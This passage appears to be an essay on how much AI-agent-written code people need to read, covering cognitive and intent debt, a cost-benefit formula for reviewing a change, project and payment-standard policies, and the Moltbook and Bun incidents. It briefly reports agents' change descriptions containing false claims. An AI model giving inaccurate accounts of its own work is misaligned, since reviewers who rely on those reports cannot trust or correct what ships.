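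One engineer's ignorance matters less if a colleague understands the code. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, therefore defines cognitive debt as a loss of shared understanding across a team. She distinguishes it from technical debt, a long-established term for shortcuts in code that make later changes harder, and from intent debt, which builds up when nobody writes down a system's goals, limits and reasons. The shop could have all three:

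| Debt | Where the problem lies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | In the code | The thirty-day rule appears in two places |
| Cognitive | In what people know | Nobody remembers that the reminder emails have their own copy of the rule |
| Intent | In missing or outdated documents | No record explains why the shop counts midnights |

Technical, cognitive and intent debt can each make the others worse. If nobody recorded why the shop counts midnights, a new engineer can't learn the reason from the documents and may add a special case in the wrong place. The next engineer will then find the code harder to follow. Storey thinks AI may reduce technical debt, because agents can tidy code and write tests, but increase the other two. Her students' simple changes kept breaking things, and she concluded that they had built up cognitive and intent debt faster than technical debt.

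She lists signs that a team has cognitive debt. People become reluctant to change the system, or their changes have results they didn't expect. New colleagues take a long time to become useful, even with documentation, and the team worries about one particular person leaving. Signs of intent debt include agents that need a lot of clarification or produce correct code that doesn't serve the intended purpose.

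To reduce cognitive debt, Storey recommends human code review, pair programming and sessions where developers explain code they did not write. A team could also have an agent rebuild a feature in a different way, if comparing the two versions would help people understand it. She advises teams to record the reasons for a decision when they make it, because they may not be able to recover them later. She also warns that if AI writes all the explanations, a team may appear to understand the system when nobody has done the thinking.

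The experiments support one step of this account, which is that people tend to learn less about code they accept from an AI than about code they write. They tested individuals for a few hours, so they don't show whether the loss accumulates across a team. The comparison with debt is also limited, because a borrower knows how much she owes but nobody has a good way to measure what a team has failed to understand. Some of it may never matter, for example if the shop deletes its Christmas promotion page in January without ever needing to change it. Storey acknowledges that some practitioners see cognitive debt as a reasonable strategy, and that others think detailed understanding is often unnecessary because managers have always trusted their teams without it.

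### Understanding on demand

Defenders of unread code can also argue that engineers don't need to understand it in advance, because an agent can explain any part of it when they need it to. On this view, time spent learning code that never breaks or changes is mostly wasted. Oertel's figures fit this argument quite well, since participants saved far more time by generating code than they later lost searching it for faults.

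There is also some direct evidence that explanations help. *TARS* (2026) describes an agent that explains code inside a programmer's editor. In a study, 18 participants understood code faster with the agent and found the work less demanding. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 participants. Access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test, taken without AI, by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted at least a week. The gain came mainly from people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had the assistant. The trial doesn't seem to have involved programming, but it shows that using AI need not reduce learning.

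However, asking the agent for an explanation doesn't guarantee understanding. Six of the agent users in Balepur's experiment asked the agent to explain the code, and they averaged 63.5% on the comprehension questions, slightly less than students who used any other kind of prompt. The developer who passed 112 tests without understanding the solution had asked the agent to inspect or explain something in about a quarter of their prompts. These are very few people, and some may have asked because they were already confused.

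The explanation may also be wrong, and an agent can't recover a reason that nobody recorded. It can tell the engineer that `days_since_delivery` counts midnights, but not whether the legal department once insisted on it. She also has to know when to ask. A good agent could probably find the second copy of the returns rule in the reminder emails before she extends the window to forty-five days, but she may not ask it to look if she thinks there is only one copy.

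To test the claim properly, researchers would need professional teams that use agents to build a large system over at least six months. They could randomly assign some engineers to read the code and explain it to each other as it grew, and others to leave it unread and question an agent only when they needed to. At the end, both groups would predict the system's behaviour in new cases, find the causes of planted failures and make changes that affect distant parts of the code. The researchers would also put errors into some of the agent's explanations to see who noticed, and count all the hours each group worked, including those the first group spent keeping up with the code.

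If the engineers who relied on the agent made no more mistakes and spent fewer hours in total, teams with similar systems could reasonably stop holding Storey's explanation sessions. If they finished ordinary jobs faster but believed the false explanations, or broke parts of the system they hadn't thought to ask about, those teams would still need people who already understood the code when something went wrong.

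## Deciding which code a person must read

Nobody has run that experiment yet, and teams can't wait for it. The shop's engineer has three hours a week for review and can't open every change in that time, so he has to choose which ones to read.

### Every line, some lines or none

The developer who writes the blog Adventures in Nodeland works on Node.js, a widely used program for running JavaScript on servers. His first instinct now is to give any problem, even a security hole, to an AI. He has shipped dozens of fixes this way, but he still reviews every line before it ships.

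If people read all the code, nobody has to guess which changes are dangerous. The line that published Home Assistant's error log looked harmless, and someone picking files to read might well have skipped it. But few people seem to keep up the habit of reading everything. *AI Coding Tip 006* advises programmers to review every line before they commit it, and a commenter calls this the rule "everyone skips". Reece (2026) quotes Matt Birchler's bet that, of the people who claim to read every line their agents write, at least 80% don't. Reece wrote in February that he read or skimmed everything, but by July he was skimming more and had stopped reading unit tests.

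At the company that He and colleagues studied, people approved about half of all pull requests without a comment. If a company thinks its engineers read every line when they actually skim, it may drop other checks it would otherwise have kept.

At the other extreme, in *No-Look Coding and the Five Stages of Grief*, Kindel (2026) claims to have built or upgraded five significant products in 120 days without seeing a line of their code. Kindel started programming in 1981 and led the team that built Windows Home Server. He reports that Robert Martin, who wrote a well-known book on clean code, doesn't read his agents' code either and relies on strict constraints instead. StrongDM's team forbids human review.

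Kindel argues that programmers used to read code because they had no other reliable way to know what a program did. He now looks hardest at the specification, then at the tests and other automatic gates, then at the running product. Once a product basically works, he deletes everything except the specification and tests, and has an agent rebuild it to a higher standard. He opens the code only in exceptional cases, such as when a test fails strangely or "something smells expensive or insecure".

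That exception is the weak point, because someone who never looks at the code can notice only faults that are visible from outside, and a missing permission check isn't visible until somebody exploits it. Kindel also doesn't say how many faults his users encountered. His experience is evidence that an expert can work this way and like the results, but it doesn't show how often the results are wrong.

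Osmani used to advise people to review every line of AI-written code. He now thinks that every change needs some review and a person responsible for the decision to ship it, but that agents can do much of the reading. He points out that in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer at Anthropic merged about eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and he doesn't believe anyone carefully reads eight times as much. In *Agentic Code Quality* (2026), he explains that he still reads some code himself but chooses where automatic constraints can replace his reading.

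The head of Mergify, which sells tools for merging code, gives more specific advice in *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You*. He would merge a routine library update automatically if it passes the tests and security scans, and spot-check a change that only tidies the code. He would save careful review for changes that alter behaviour, touch shared interfaces or would be hard to reverse. This is mostly sensible, but somebody has to know that a change only tidies the code, and the agent's description isn't enough, given how many of the reports Yang and colleagues checked contained a bad claim.

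Many teams already read selectively without having decided to. *Agentic Code Review* cites a 31.3% rise in pull requests merged with no review, because reviewers couldn't keep up. The figure comes from a company that sells to this market, so it should be treated with some caution. If reviewers skip whatever arrives when they are busy, the most dangerous changes may go unread.

### A rule for one change

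Osmani thinks that how soon a team can stop reading its code depends on how hard it is to check unread work and to undo a failure that the checks miss. Anyone can check the wording of the shop's reminder emails at a glance and correct it in minutes. A program that merges duplicate customer accounts is much harder to check, because testers would struggle to cover every way two accounts can conflict. Its failures are also harder to undo, because once it has overwritten real records, the shop may never get them back.

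These costs suggest a rule for a single change. A person should read it when

$$p \times r \times L + U > c$$

Here *p* is the chance that a serious defect remains after all other checks, *r* is the chance that reading finds it, and *L* is the loss the defect would cause if it shipped. *U* is the value of the understanding the reader gains, and *c* is the cost of reading. Osmani's first cost affects *p*, because a team that can easily check unread work will check it more thoroughly and leave fewer defects. His second cost is part of *L*.

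Suppose a change takes half an hour to read and the engineer's time costs $150 an hour, so *c* is $75. Suppose *p* is 0.5%, *r* is 40% and *U* is zero. These numbers are illustrative, although 40% is slightly better than the average reviewer managed in Edmundson's experiment.

| | Fault that the shop can reverse | Permanent loss of customer data |
|---|---|---|
| Loss (*L*) | $2,000 | $5 million |
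| Average loss that reading prevents (*p* × *r* × *L*) | $4 | $10,000 |
| Value of *p* at which reading just pays | 9.4% | About 1 in 27,000 |

The engineer should read the second change but not the first, even if his estimate of *p* is ten times too high or too low. With these values of *p* and *r*, reading pays when the loss is above $37,500, so his estimates matter most for changes with tens of thousands of dollars at stake.

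One change can contain several kinds of defect, and averaging them can mislead. If a change has a 5% chance of a $2,000 fault and a 0.01% chance of a $5 million one, and reading it would catch 40% of each, then reading prevents an average loss of $40 from the common fault and $200 from the rare one. An engineer who considered only the common fault might decide not to read the change.

He should also run cheaper checks before he reads the code. If an automatic test removes nine in ten of the defects that could cause the data loss, the value of reading drops from $10,000 to $1,000. It may drop further, because the remaining defects are probably harder to see, which lowers *r*. But $1,000 is still far more than $75.

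The rule treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $5 million the same as losing $5,000. That may be reasonable for a large company, but a shop that would go bankrupt from a $5 million loss should give that loss extra weight.

### The value of understanding

Setting *U* to zero biases the calculation against reading. If there is an even chance that the engineer will have to modify the code within a year, and having read it would then save him two hours, *U* is 0.5 × 2 × $150 = $150. That would justify reading the code even if it were certain to be correct. For a Christmas promotion page that the shop will delete in January, *U* is close to zero.

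*The AI Tarpit* (2026) argues for a high *U*. Someone who doesn't read the code leaves the design choices to the AI and misses chances to improve them. For example, a person who glances at a script may realise that a small change would let it run in a web browser. The essay also warns that systems accumulate complexity, and that AI is better at adding code than removing it. Eventually the AI can't make a change without breaking something, and nobody on the team understands the system well enough to help. It accepts that reading the code is a waste of attention for prototypes and quick charts.

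Kindel replies that AI systems are excellent at spotting poor structure and needless complexity if someone asks them to look, and that they review better than a tired person reading their fortieth change. He says he has demonstrated this mainly to himself. Even if he is right, his reply only addresses the state of the code, and a team could have well-organised code and still not know why the shop counts midnights.

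The previous experiments suggest that *U* is real but don't measure its size. It is probably largest for code that many other parts depend on, such as an interface that assumes one delivery date per order. If a reader questions that assumption before the rest of the site relies on it, the shop can change it in an afternoon.

### Estimating the risk in unread code

Of the five quantities, *p* is the hardest to know, especially for code that nobody has read. A team learns of a defect when someone reads the code, a check fails or a user runs into trouble. If nobody reads the code, the team may have recorded few defects because there are few or because nobody has looked. Old records may also be a poor guide to new changes, because the model behind the agent may have changed. The code the engineer opened because it looked suspicious probably contains more faults than the rest, so he can't rely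 on it to estimate *p* for other code.

Random sampling avoids some of these problems. The shop could take a random sample of the changes it merged unread and have someone read them carefully. The share in which the reader finds a serious defect estimates *p* × *r*, and the rule uses only that product. If the reader finds serious defects in two of 200 changes, the estimate is 1%, and reading is worth its cost whenever *L* is above $7,500. But with defects found in only two changes, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 3.6%.

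The team also needs *r* to estimate *p* on its own. Someone can plant 20 known faults in copies of the code and count how many the reader notices. If he notices eight, *r* is 40% and *p* is about 2.5%, assuming the planted faults are as hard to spot as the real ones.

A clean sample can justify leaving similar changes unread, at least when the losses are small. With *U* at zero, reading isn't worth the cost if *p* × *r* is below *c*/*L*. By the 3/*n* rule, the number of clean readings the team needs to show this with 95% confidence is

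$$n \approx \frac{3L}{c}$$

For a $2,000 fault this comes to 80 readings, which would cost $6,000. The shop could recover that by not reading the next 80 changes. For the $5 million loss, it would need 200,000 clean readings, which would cost $15 million. The sample costs about three times the loss, whatever each reading costs. Sampling therefore can't justify leaving code unread if a fault in it could ruin the company. The shop would need another reason, such as a proof or a limit on what the code can do.

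The team should also sample each kind of code separately. Eighty clean changes to page layouts would reveal almost nothing about changes to refunds.

### What to read first

An engineer can apply the rule without estimating every number, because some kinds of code clearly combine a large loss with faults that other checks miss:

| Code | Why reading it pays | What the shop's engineer should look for |
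|---|---|---|
| Access control | People with permission never notice that a check is missing | Whether the page confirms that the person asking for a refund placed the order |
| Money | Small errors add up, and the shop may not recover what it paid out | Whether the refund limit applies to each message or to the whole order |
| Irreversible changes to data | Reverting the code doesn't bring back deleted records | Which records the program can delete, and whether anyone has tried restoring the backup |
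| Concurrency, where operations overlap in time | Ordinary tests seldom produce the harmful timing | What happens if a second click arrives before the first refund finishes |
| Boundaries between trusted and untrusted parts | Attackers choose the input | Whether an uploaded file can decide what kinds of object the program creates |
| Tests and specifications | A gap in them lets through faults in other code | Whether any test asks for a refund on someone else's order |

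Access control is a good place to start reading. Wu's agents did badly on it, so *p* may be high even after the functional tests pass. The evidence is often in a few lines, which keeps *c* low, and an experienced reader has a fair chance of noticing a missing check. Concurrency is harder to judge by reading, so the engineer should also test it.

Reece has stopped reading unit tests, whereas Kindel reads test plans with far more suspicion than he ever read code. Kindel's choice seems better. Suppose a gap in one test file adds 0.1 percentage points to *p* for 500 later changes, each with $2,000 at stake. That gap costs the shop $1,000 on average. If one test file in five has such a gap and a reader notices 40% of them, reading a test file saves an average of $80, compared with $4 for reading one of the changes.

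Developers' preferences largely agree with this list. In *What Should I Do?*, Choudhuri, Moussaoui and colleagues (2026) drew up 35 guidelines from the answers of 860 developers at Microsoft, then asked 258 others at Microsoft, its subsidiary GitHub and the drug company Pfizer to rate them. Of those who gave a definite answer, 84% wanted to ban AI from making final decisions critical to security or performance, 86% wanted to ban it from changing live systems, security settings or access controls on its own, and 83% wanted to ban it from certifying its own work. Only 8.3% of the Microsoft developers invited to the second survey responded, and people with strong views may have been more likely to respond. The guidelines call for human approval, which a person can give without reading the code.

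The engineer can use the list only if he can recognise a dangerous change before he reads it. A program can hold back for review every change that edits the files for payments, login or database structure, which is more reliable than trusting the agent's summary. But this filter would miss a change to the reminder emails that calls the refund function.

Restricting what most of the code can do is safer. If the shop's sales reports connect to the database through a read-only account, no bug in them can delete an order. If every refund has to go through one short function that checks the customer and the limit, the engineer can read that function closely and worry less about the code that calls it. He still has to confirm that nothing can reach the payment system without going through that function. The shop can then use an agent's unread code for most of the site without risking much money.

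### What projects and standards require

The person who decides whether to read a change doesn't always bear the consequences of a bad decision. A programmer who sends an unread change to an open-source project leaves the work of reading it to the volunteers who maintain the project. LLVM, a project that provides the core of several major compilers, uses the term "extractive contribution" for this. Its policy requires the benefit of a change to outweigh the effort maintainers put into reviewing it.

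LLVM lets contributors use any tools they like, but they must read and review everything a language model wrote before asking anyone else to review it. The contributor counts as the author and is fully accountable. Contributors must also be able to answer questions about their work, which gives maintainers some way to tell whether they understand it. The project bans agents that act in its online spaces without human approval, and it bans the use of AI on the simple problems it sets aside for newcomers to learn from.

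The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* requires the human submitter to review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. Each contribution to Linux carries a "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit it. An AI must not add that line, because only a person can legally make the declaration. When an assistant finds a bug that isn't trivial, it has to try to demonstrate the bug, write a fix and state what it couldn't test. It must never send the bug report itself.

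These policies make sense for Linux and LLVM, because a fault in either can affect a great many other programs. They also protect the people whose time is scarcest. But the maintainers of these projects can't tell whether a contributor read the code or only skimmed it.

Payment rules are less strict about whether a person reads the code. The shop takes cards, so its software may fall under the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024). The standard requires a company to review custom software for vulnerabilities before release if the software is part of, or connected to, the systems that handle card data. Automatic tools can do the review, so the shop could meet this requirement without anyone reading the code. If a person does it, that person must know about secure coding and must not have written the code, and a manager must approve the result.

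Under LLVM's policy, an engineer is the author of code that his own agent wrote. If the same is true under the payment standard, a colleague has to do the manual review instead of him.

In separate, non-binding guidance on AI, the PCI Security Standards Council adds that AI systems can't accept responsibility and shouldn't give management approval. It also advises against automating the whole process from writing software to deploying it. A person has to be responsible for the release, but the council doesn't tell that person to read every line. Aviation's rules for critical software are stricter about examining the source code.

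Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* asks who would be liable if StrongDM's access software failed because of an error no human had seen. It could be the engineers who designed the process, the company whose model wrote the code, or the company that sold the product. The article argues that existing law assumes somebody looked at the work. It adds that customers have no standard for judging a satisfaction score, and that vendors still use the disclaimers they used when people wrote and reviewed the code. It suggests a confident vendor could instead offer a warranty based on its test results, but no vendor has yet done so, partly because insurers have no way to price the risk.

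The article is right that customers would struggle to assess such a product, but its claim that nobody would be responsible is less convincing. A company that sells a faulty access system will probably find it hard to avoid blame by pointing out that nobody read the code. Whether anyone read it seems more likely to matter when a court asks if the company took reasonable care. A written record of which code the company left unread, why, and what other checks it used could then help its case.

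### Moltbook's open database

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, announced that he "didn't write a single line of code" for it. The security company Wiz reports in *Hacking Moltbook* that its researchers browsed the site like ordinary users early in 2026 and within minutes found a key in the code that the site sends to every visitor's browser. With that key, anyone could read and change the whole database without logging in.

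The exposed data included 35,000 email addresses, some 4,000 private messages and about 1.5 million tokens that the agents used as passwords, according to CPO Magazine. Moltbook reportedly secured the database within hours of hearing from Wiz. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Fortune (2026) that Wiz had found the same simple exposure in many other applications built this way, and that Moltbook had been made with "zero human touch".

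Under this rule, Schlicht should have had someone check this part of the site. If a leak would cost him $100,000 and the other numbers stay the same, reading the code is worth the cost when *p* is above about 1 in 530. The chance of a serious mistake in access rules that nobody had looked at was surely higher than that.

Reading only the browser code wouldn't have revealed the fault, though. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More* explains that the key is meant to be public and is harmless if the database has rules about which rows each user may see. Moltbook's database had no such rules. A reader could have found the key in the browser code, looked it up and correctly concluded that publishing it was normal. To find the fault, they had to check the database settings and notice that the rules were missing. A test would have been easier still, since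 anyone could have used the key to request a private message without logging in.

The potential loss from a leak also grew after launch. Leaving the code unread might have been reasonable when the site had ten users and a leak would hardly have mattered, but it wasn't once the database held 1.5 million tokens. A team that leaves code unread because little is at stake needs to reconsider when more people start to rely on that code.

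### Bun's regressions

Bun's move to Rust led to a different kind of failure. The 535,000 translated lines were far too many for people to read in full, and by July the team knew of 19 regressions. Reading the code at 300 lines an hour would have taken nearly 1,800 hours and cost about $270,000, more than the translation itself. If a reader had noticed 40% of the regressions, each one found would have cost about $35,000.

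Bun's team would probably have been wrong to spend that much, because it had a canary version, users who reported problems and engineers who could fix them quickly. But this estimate counts only the team's losses. If one regression wasted ten minutes for each of 2,000 developers, whose time also costs $150 an hour, they lost $50,000 in total, and reading the code starts to look worthwhile. The estimate also leaves out defects that users hadn't yet found.

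Reading selected parts would have taken much less time. Rust programmers have to mark code as `unsafe` if it uses operations whose memory safety the compiler can't check, so a text search can find those places in seconds. Bun reads files that strangers may have written, so a memory fault in it is a security risk. Someone following the rule would have read the `unsafe` code first, and might have noticed the invalid memory references that outsiders reported in May.

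The same reader would probably have passed over the mistake that lowered the limit on long filenames, because it had nothing to do with money or permissions. A program that compared the constants in the old and new versions might have found it in minutes.
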